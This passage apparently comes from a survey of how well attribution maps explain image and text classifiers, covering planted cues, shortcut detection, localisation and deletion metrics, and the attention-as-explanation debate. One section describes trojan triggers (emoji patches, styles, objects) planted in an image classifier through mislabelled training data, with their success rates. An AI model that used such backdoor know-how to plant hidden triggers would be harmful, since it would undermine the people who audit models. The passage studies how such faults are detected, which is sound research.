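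A reader can also learn less from an accurate map when the planted cue is a blur rather than a watermark. A watermark occupies its own pixels, and anyone who looks there will see it. A blur or a shift in hue changes pixels that also show leaves, sky or feathers. Even if a map correctly highlights the whole altered region, the reader sees highlighted leaves and may wrongly conclude that the network recognises a bird by its habitat.

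Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted cues of both kinds in a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. They mislabelled a small fraction of its training pictures to teach it trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four of the twelve triggers are patches. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four are styles that change the look of the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat, which makes the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, 98.1% of the time. The last four are ordinary objects in the photograph. A fork was meant to make the network answer "cicada", but does so only 30.8% of the time.

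Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained the trigger patch, and measured how closely each map matched the patch's outline. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all. This was an easy version of the task, because in practice an investigator might have no picture containing the trigger, and an attribution map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture.

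They didn't score the maps on the style triggers, and it is hard to see how they could have. If the trigger is a jaguar's coat pattern spread over the entire picture, a faithful map would highlight the entire picture without showing that the pattern was the trigger. Methods that generate new images to produce a given answer don't need a picture that contains the trigger, but they didn't reveal the styles to people either.

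Casper and colleagues caution that failure on their benchmark may not be strong evidence against a method. Twelve triggers are a small sample. But networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real faults could be harder to find than planted ones.

### Finding a cue that nobody has described

Most of these experiments measure whether a map covers a cue the experimenter already knows about. People who check a model for faults have to notice the cue and then decide that something is wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined both steps by planting four kinds of bug: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, layers whose weights had been reset, and test pictures unlike anything in the training data.

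Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown skies and forests with no animal, the network still gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with two references, using structural similarity (SSIM). The first reference put all the weight on the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while random maps scored almost zero. The second was weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They concluded that the methods could identify the network's reliance on the background.

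That conclusion needs qualification. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08 against the background-only reference, yet one of them had the highest score against the second reference. Because the second reference comes partly from the method under test, a high score may show only that the method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They trained a network on these pictures and found that it did well on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. High accuracy on empty backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the animals, and a map that highlights a dog might be correct.

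The maps didn't reveal wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map it got when its label was correct. The two looked alike for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. This may not be a flaw in the methods, because a network can rely on a dog's head whether it labels the animal a dog or a bird, so a faithful map could look the same in both cases. The mistake is in how the network links that evidence to a label, which the map doesn't show.

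Resetting the weights confirmed that several methods with altered backward rules don't respond to changes in the higher layers. When the test pictures were unlike the training data, the maps sometimes looked like those from a network trained on such pictures, so a normal-looking map didn't guarantee that the network had learned the subject.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and the attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median ratings for three of the five versions of the model:

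| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the model with misleading backgrounds, most participants said that the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they had expected. Many still didn't reject the model, and some recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same as for the normal model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but overwhelmingly because they could see that its predictions were the wrong breed. The maps would have been most useful for the model with misleading backgrounds, because its predictions looked fine, but they made participants doubt that model more often than they helped them reach a decision.

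In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew what the planted cue was. Adebayo's *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder problem of finding a cue that the user doesn't know about in advance. Explanations that work for a suspected cue were less effective at revealing an unexpected one, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps could also suggest that a model relied on a planted cue when it didn't. Such false alarms are a serious problem because each one takes work to investigate, and a method that often produces them soon stops being useful.

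*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. A good score would show that the explanations contain the information needed to detect a cue, but not that a person would detect it from a single heatmap with no sound model for comparison.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method on the real model, developers train a similar model that is certain to use a known cue and check that the method highlights it. This test can rule out a method that misses watermarks, but finding watermarks is little evidence that a method will also find blur, and developers still have to think of the right cues to test.

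### Why the tag on the horse pictures was readable

Maps have exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers often call such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

In the best-known example from image recognition, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used attribution maps to find that a classifier was recognising horses by a source tag, a line of text on the photograph giving its source. They report this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

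The tag was an ideal cue for a map to reveal. It was separate from the horse, so highlighting its location singled out one candidate. The map showed only the location, but any viewer who looked there could recognise the tag and know it was irrelevant. The suspicion that the classifier relies on the tag is then easy to check by erasing it from a horse picture and seeing whether the classifier still labels the picture "horse".

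If the horse pictures had instead been slightly blurred or warmer in colour, the same method might have highlighted the horse and the grass, and the map would have looked reassuring. The doctor-and-nurse classifier was an intermediate case, because its maps highlighted the face and hair, where several possible cues are located.

Even for the tag, the map doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the shapes of the letters, their colour or the contrast between the text and the picture. Someone who only wants to repair the classifier doesn't need to know which, because cropping the tag out of the training pictures removes all three.

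## Does a map that covers the right region show what the model relies on?

Planted-cue tests require the experimenter to know which cue the model uses. Nobody knows this for a network that reads real scans, so researchers usually either compare its map with a region that people have marked, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour, or alter the parts of the scan that the map ranks highest and see how the output changes. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

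### Overlap with a marked region

The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked region. Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map:

relevance mass accuracy = total score inside the region ÷ total score of the map

Relevance rank accuracy depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their sizes. For a region of 500 pixels, it is the share of the 500 highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region.

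Suppose a scan has four equal parts, A, B, C and D, and a radiologist has marked A and B as tumour. A map gives them scores of 5, 2, 3 and 0, in that order. The highest score is in A, so the map gets a hit in the pointing game. Relevance mass accuracy is (5 + 2)/10, or 70%. The marked region has two parts, and of the two highest-scoring parts, A and C, only A is in it, so relevance rank accuracy is 50%.

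The network's output appears nowhere in these calculations, which only measure agreement with the radiologist.

### Removing and restoring pixels

A deletion curve tests whether the network relies most on the pixels that the map scores highest. The tester removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest, usually by painting over them, and plots the probability of the chosen class after each step. If the network does rely most on the high-scoring pixels, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small.

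In the four-part scan, suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.9 for "tumour". Here is how the map above compares with a second map that ranks C first:

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C, D | 5, 2, 3, 0 | 3, 2, 5, 0 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Order of removal | A, C, B, D | C, A, B, D |
| Probability after each removal | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
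| Area under the deletion curve | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The second map would look worse to a radiologist, but it describes this network better, because removing C hurts the prediction more than removing A. C might contain a label that the scanner printed.

An insertion curve runs the other way. It starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a large area. A related score, IROF (iterative removal of features), removes whole regions instead of single pixels, and higher values are better. (Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply similar ideas to the words of a text.)

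Insertion and deletion scores can disagree even when the map is faultless. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with brightness 1, and a model outputs twice the brightness of the brighter one. Deleting either pixel leaves the output at 2, and restoring either pixel to a black image raises the output to 2. This model gets the best possible insertion curve and a poor deletion curve, whichever pixel the map ranks first. A model that outputs 2ab, where a and b are the two brightnesses, needs both pixels, so it gets the best possible deletion curve and a poor insertion curve. The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the map, which matters when comparing maps from two networks.

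Neither curve shows which features of a region the network used. Painting over C removes its brightness, texture and any letters on it all at once, so a steep fall shows only that the region matters. A good score doesn't even show that the map is specific to the class. Guided Backpropagation did well in a similar test, although its maps hardly depend on the class.

### Damaged inputs and retraining

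Greying out part of a scan produces an image unlike any seen in training by a network trained on whole scans. If the predicted probability then falls, the cause may be the lost evidence, or it may be the grey patch's sharp edges or odd brightness. A grey square in a dark lung could even look like a mass and raise the probability of cancer. The network's behaviour on these altered scans is therefore weak evidence of how it treats an ordinary one.

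How pixels are removed can also change which method scores best. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps for a network that classifies videos by reading them as a long sequence of small patches. They removed patches either by filling them with the video's average value or by dropping them from the sequence. Their method, also called READ, lowers a patch's score when the network's layers are inconsistent about it. Weakening that step improved the maps' faithfulness scores within each frame when patches were filled, but worsened them when patches were dropped.

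Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a different remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an average value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
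4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare the drop with the drop after removing pixels at random.

The new network was trained on many images with holes, so the holes are no longer unusual inputs. By this test, many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of the image did better than random removal.

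ROAR tests a new network, trained on images with the marked pixels removed, rather than the one that produced the maps. Suppose a watermark and a tumour both predict the label, and the original network uses only the watermark. A correct map marks the watermark, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the tumour instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map scores poorly. If a map closely traces each object, the new network may also be able to identify the class from the shape of the hole. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels carry information about the label that the rest of the image lacks, not whether the original network relied on them.

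### A map that ignores the video

Trędowicz and colleagues also checked how well a map can score on overlap without explaining anything. One of their controls, the centre map, is a fixed map centred on the frame and uses neither the video nor the network. They compared it with random scores and four attribution methods on short videos of hands handling objects, in which people had drawn boxes around both. The middle column below gives the share of frames, across 300 videos, in which the highest score fell inside a box. The last column is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with patches ranked within each frame.

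| Map | Pointing game | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Centre | 0.70 | 0.101 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.205 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.364 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.451 |

(MambaLRP is a version of relevance propagation for this type of network.)

The centre map, which always marks the middle of the frame, tied with Integrated Gradients and beat Layer-CAM at pointing because people tend to film objects there. It scored well below both on faithfulness. The pointing results alone would not have shown whether a method used the network or just marked a fixed spot.

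Even the random map hit a box 44% of the time, because the boxes cover about half of the frame. A localisation score means little without a random map's score on the same pictures for comparison.

Overlap still has some value despite the table's results. MambaLRP and READ clearly beat the centre map at pointing, and they also had the best faithfulness scores. The centre map's advantage is also only spatial. When Trędowicz and colleagues looked for the moment in an instructional video that showed a given step, the centre map's top frame fell within the step in only 7.3% of videos, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores. When the network was given only a few frames of a video, it was also more accurate with frames chosen by attribution than with evenly spaced ones.

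Even a perfect pointing score on these videos wouldn't show which movement the network detected, or whether it detected one at all. The network sorts the videos into 174 classes that depend on what the hand does, not on which object it holds. The hand and the object are the right region to mark whether the hand is lifting the object or pushing it. MambaLRP, which had the best pointing score, gave quite similar maps for the network's top two predicted classes, with a correlation of 0.70. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 0.32.

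### Do larger networks have better-placed maps?

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks, which often classify more accurately, also produce maps that match the object more closely. They compared eleven networks with between 6.9 million and 302.8 million weights, using chest X-rays of COVID-19, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They trained each network three times and made maps with five methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

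They ran 90 comparisons between networks of the same family. In 48 of them they found no significant difference. A smaller network matched or beat the largest in 31, and the largest came first in only 11. Most of the differences were negligible or small. Pretraining a network on a large collection of other images didn't reliably help either. Of 60 comparisons, 30 showed no significant difference, and the other 30 split evenly for and against. (One of the pretrained networks never converged on two of the three sets of images, which weakens that result.)

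How much this shows depends on how far the maps were above chance, and often they were hardly above it. One of the two scores in the study, which Cedro and Chlebus devised, averages the share of the positive score that lies inside the marked region and the share of the negative score that lies outside it. If the region covers 18% of the image, as it does on average for the COVID-19 X-rays, a random map with positive and negative scores gets

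(0.18 + 0.82)/2 = 0.5

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients scored almost exactly 0.5 on all three sets of images.

Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so the second share is zero. Cedro and Chlebus give Grad-CAM's baseline as 0, but a uniformly bright map would score 0.18/2 = 0.09. Grad-CAM's scores of 0.10 to 0.15 on the COVID-19 X-rays are much less impressive against a baseline of 0.09 than against 0. When most maps score this close to chance, failing to find an advantage for larger networks isn't strong evidence that none exists.

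Cedro and Chlebus are careful to define quality as agreement with the marked region, which is not the same as faithfulness.

### Chest X-rays

The pneumothorax X-rays gave the worst overlap, although the networks classified them reasonably well. The best networks reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning they ranked a random X-ray with pneumothorax above a random one without it 87% of the time. But the relevance rank accuracy of their maps was about 1% to 3%. The marked regions cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so random scores would do about as well.

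The low overlap scores have several possible explanations. As Cedro and Chlebus point out, a map that narrowly misses a tiny region loses almost all of its score, even if the network picked up a rough sign of disease nearby. The network may also have used something else, perhaps a tube that doctors had inserted to treat the condition. Or the maps may have misrepresented what the network used. The score is equally low in all three cases, so it can signal a problem but can't identify which one.

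Other researchers have compared saliency maps with trained localization networks and with radiologists. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained specifically to locate pneumothorax and pneumonia did so better than any of the saliency methods. Every saliency method also failed at least one of the study's criteria, which included whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized and whether they stayed similar when the network was retrained. In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared saliency methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but none of them matched the radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex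 shapes.

These are good reasons not to use a classifier's saliency map as a disease detector, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. A classifier trained only on the labels "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" doesn't have to use the whole diseased area, so a faithful map might mark one corner of it and score badly.

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) considers a heatmap for an X-ray that a network has labelled as pneumonia. Even if the map is in the right place, the highlighted area may contain the cloudy patch that a doctor would look for, as well as part of the heart's outline or a texture that comes from the X-ray machine. The map doesn't show which of these the network used, so the clinician has to guess. Clinicians will naturally guess the feature they would have used themselves,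 which makes a network that is right for a bad reason appear to reason like a doctor.

More precise localisation can't resolve this objection. Shrinking the highlighted area would rule out the heart's outline, but the cloudy patch and its texture occupy the same pixels, so the map can't show which of them the model relies on.

### Brain tumours

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured overlap and reliance on the same networks. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Each scan shows one of three kinds of tumour, and radiologists had outlined it. The researchers trained the same type of network in two ways. One version learned only to name the kind of tumour. The other also had to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when they flipped or cropped the scan:

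map of the flipped scan ≈ flipped map of the original scan

The extra training objective penalised maps that broke this rule. It never used the radiologists' outlines. These are the averages over five ways of dividing the patients into training and test groups:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
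| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but of the three measures of reliance, insertion improved, deletion got worse, and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report overlap and faithfulness separately and should not treat a gain in one as a gain in the other.

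The conclusion is sound, but the experiment covers only one set of scans, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were also no larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients. The data are therefore better evidence that faithfulness did not clearly improve than that the measures conflict.

The perturbation scores also come from two different networks, so part of the difference between them may be due to how each network handles damaged scans. With ordinary training, meningioma scans had an insertion area of 0.96 and a deletion area of 0.69, while pituitary tumour scans had 0.43 and 0.07. A network that tends to predict meningioma whenever most of the scan is missing would produce this pattern with almost any map.

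Both versions classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumour scans correctly, but the highest Grad-CAM score fell on the tumour in only 7% of these scans with ordinary training and 13% with the extra objective. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that one can predict the kind of tumour in these scans without looking at the tumour. The surrounding anatomy and the choice of brain slice both provide clues. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice at that level may by itself strongly suggest a pituitary tumour.

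If the network was relying on that hint, a map that avoided the tumour was correct, and moving the map onto the tumour would have made it more plausible but less faithful. Akter and colleagues don't claim to know whether this happened. Consistency doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A label printed on a scan flips with the scan, so a map that always highlights the label is perfectly consistent.

### In defence of the hit rate

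Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a model that answers questions about X-rays in text. For each answer, it can produce a map based on Grad-CAM, and the map changes with the question, so asking about rib fractures highlights different places from asking about pneumothorax. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) warns readers not to treat the highlighted area as an outline of the disease. It argues that a model can use the correct part of the body without its map tracing the edge of the lesion. The report therefore rejects scores that reward a close match with the outline, and counts a hit if the highlighted region falls within the area that experts marked.

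This is a reasonable defence of coarse maps. A Grad-CAM grid is too coarse to trace a thin strip of air beside a lung, so it will score poorly on any measure that requires such a tracing, regardless of what the network used. The warning also guards against misreading, because an oncologist who took the red area for the extent of a tumour could badly misjudge its size.

Mall and colleagues then compared the hit rate with the accuracy of the answers on the same X-rays:

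| X-rays | Correct answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bone fractures | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| Chest findings | 61.2% | 90.2% |

On the chest X-rays, the map highlighted the right region in 90.2% of cases, but the model gave the right answer in only 61.2%. Even if the region was right every time the answer was, at least 29% of cases combined a correct region with a wrong answer. On the fractures, the model answered correctly while the map highlighted the wrong region in at least 11.5% of cases.

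Mall and colleagues take the chest result as evidence that the maps show what the model was looking at, rather than merely justifying its answer afterwards. They compare the wrong answers to those of a radiologist who looks at the right spot and draws the wrong conclusion. They may be right, but a question about fluid around the lungs already suggests where to look, and a model could learn to highlight the usual place without detecting any fluid. Mall and colleagues give no hit rate for a random map, or for one that marks the usual place for each finding, so it is hard to know how much of the 90.2% depended on the X-ray itself. More practically for a doctor, a well-placed map was poor assurance that the answer was correct.

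### How maps helped to expose the COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and some reported excellent accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that such networks did much worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not seen in training. Saliency maps helped explain why, because they often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so a network could infer the source, and therefore the label, from the style of a marker.

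These maps would have failed on an overlap score because they highlighted letters instead of the lungs, but that is also why they were useful. The letters, like the source tag on the horse pictures, were easy to recognise as irrelevant.

In addition to using the maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw a negative X-ray so that it would look positive, and vice versa. The networks changed the markers, which supported what the maps had suggested. They also changed the brightness of parts of the image, which a heatmap of the same area could not have shown.

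## Do highlighted words explain a text classifier's decision?

Suppose a classifier rates the film review "not bad at all" as positive, and a saliency map highlights "not" and "bad". The map doesn't show whether the classifier has learned that "not" reverses whatever follows it or has memorised "not bad" as a phrase of praise. If the map shows only the size of each word's contribution and not its direction, it also leaves open a third possibility, that the classifier counted "not" as a negative word and called the review positive in spite of it, perhaps because of "at all".

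A map with signs would rule out the third possibility, because "not" would get a negative score. The first two are harder to tell apart. Suppose that in both classifiers "bad" alone scores −2, "not" alone scores 0, "not bad" scores 2, and "at all" adds nothing. Both classifiers give the same score to every selection of words from this sentence, so any method that removes words produces the same map for both. But if "terrible" alone also scores −2, the first classifier gives "not terrible" a score of 2 and the second gives it −2.

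The grammatical role of a word is feature content, and a correct token map can leave it out. Most research on text has examined a more basic question, which is whether the highlighted words are the ones the classifier relies on. (Token maps do respond to the model's weights, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found them more sensitive to randomization than image maps.)

### Removing the unimportant words

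If a map ranks words correctly, one would expect the top words to make some sense as the basis for the answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this by deleting words from the bottom of the ranking. They define the importance of a word as the confidence lost when it is removed:

importance of xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

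Here f(y | x) is the probability the model gives its original answer y. In practice, they approximated each word's importance with the gradient times the word's embedding, which picked the same words for removal. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the scores, and repeats while the answer stays the same. They also explored several deletion orders at once to find the shortest possible remainder.

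"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tests input reduction on three tasks in which the model reads a short text along with a second input, and shortens only the short text. In one example, a reading-comprehension model was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

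This was typical. Questions about passages shrank to 2.3 words on average, as did questions about pictures. In the third task, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The model's answers stayed correct on the reduced versions, by design. The workers' accuracy usually fell a long way:

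| Task | Full text | Reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The first row is an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the others are percentages. When the workers had to choose between a reduced text and one shortened at random to the same length, they chose each almost equally often.

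The model's answer to "did" alone doesn't show that this word determined its answer to the full question, because the passage about Tesla was still there and the model may give the same answer to almost any question about it. Single words can also be real evidence in a flawed dataset. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced sentence pairs to a second model with a different architecture, its answers matched the first model's 81.3% of the time. With three possible answers, that is far above chance, so the fragments probably contain cues that both models had learned from the data.

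Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models' overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data. In one supporting example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient ranks "Broncos" as the least important word, so it is removed first. Nobody could answer the question without it, yet the model's confidence hardly changes. The map correctly showed that the model was not using the team's name, which would be useful to a developer who noticed the low score.

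The maps were unstable, however. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when the reduction removed "QuickBooks". A map implies that each word has its own weight in the answer, as in a linear model, but here one word's score depended heavily on whether another was present.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be accurate on full texts and unsure about reduced ones. The new training objective was

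sum of log f(y | x) over full texts + λ × sum of the entropy of f over reduced texts

where entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers, and λ sets the balance. Accuracy on full texts barely changed. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on reduced questions about passages rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. How sensible the surviving words look therefore depends partly on the model's training, even when the attribution method stays the same.

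### Attention weights as a map

Many text models compute a set of word weights as part of making a prediction, and it is tempting to use those as the map. In the classifiers that started the dispute over this practice, an encoder first turns each word into a vector hₜ. The attention layer then gives each vector a weight αₜ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the rest of the network sees only the weighted average

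h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

An attention weight is the share of a word's vector in this average. A gradient score measures how the output would respond to a change in the word. The two can differ because the output also depends on what the vectors contain. Suppose two words have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the final layer maps their vectors to 0.1 and 5. The first word contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the word with the smaller weight matters more. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

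Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and sentence pairs, mainly with recurrent encoders. These encoders read the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information about all the others.

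The first test used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and about 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradient scores was 0.37. On the task of distinguishing baseball posts from hockey posts, it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, the average τ was about 0.65 on both tasks. On all but one dataset, gradient scores also agreed better than attention did with the effect of leaving a word out.

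For the second test, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had a very large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention fell on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They found alternative weights that fell on "was" and gave essentially the same output.

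A recurrent encoder could easily produce this result. In the extreme case where it gives every word the same vector h, the weighted average is h whatever the attention weights are, because they add up to 1. Attention on "waste" is then not evidence that the word itself was important, since the information in its vector could have come from anywhere in the review. Jain and Wallace did find an exception. When a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

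In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights identify which vectors matter to later layers, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their main models apply attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the last attention layer.

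Removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But removing it left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents in each of four datasets. This doesn't necessarily mean the weights are wrong, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of their attention weight until the decision changed, then repeated this in the order given by the gradient with respect to each weight. If the gradient's order changes the decision after fewer removals, attention has not put the most important items first. This was common. In every model with an encoder, the number of documents on which the gradient's order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which attention's order did. In models without an encoder,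 where each vector comes from a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but they objected to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and shuffled or optimised the weights directly, separately for each text, so no actual network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

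They proposed four tests. In the first, they forced the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so the learned weights contributed little there and changing them could prove little. In the second, they trained networks from eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary with the seed alone. The weights varied a lot for one class of the diabetes data, which makes the alternative weights found there less remarkable.

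For their third test, they took the attention weights from a recurrent network and used them in a much simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. Then, for the fourth, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. It minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

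Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace constructed, these came from a single set of learned parameters that had to work for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried them in the simple model. These are its F1 scores with each set of weights:

| Weights used in the simple model | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
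| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, and the alternative weights were much worse, even though the network that produced them classified film reviews as well as the original did. (The diabetes comparison is less clean, because the imitating network's own F1 score had fallen to 0.690 from the original's 0.775. On a third dataset, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights helped just as much as the original ones.)

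So the original attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a list of good keywords written by a person might also help the simple model, and that list would not explain the original network. The test is evidence that the weights identify relevant words, but it doesn't show that the network's decision depended on those words.

The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, the imitating network's attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69, while its predictions differed by 0.022 on average. A properly trained network can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, so one can't infer the attention from the predictions. But the imitator is a separate network, and its attention might correctly describe its own workings. The test leaves open whether the original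 network's attention is faithful to the original network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what an explanation has to do. An explanation that only needs to give a plausible reason for the prediction should be tested by asking people, and it doesn't matter if other explanations exist. But their own results should make researchers cautious about claiming to have the one faithful account of how the network got from the words to the answer. That seems right, but most people who look at highlighted words want to know why the model gave its answer, so a plausible reason isn't enough for them. Both sides worked with recurrent networks that had one or two attention layers, so their results don't automatically apply to the large generative models in use now.

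### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately

The dispute made it important to score the two properties separately. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Agreement with these marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, they proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

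comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

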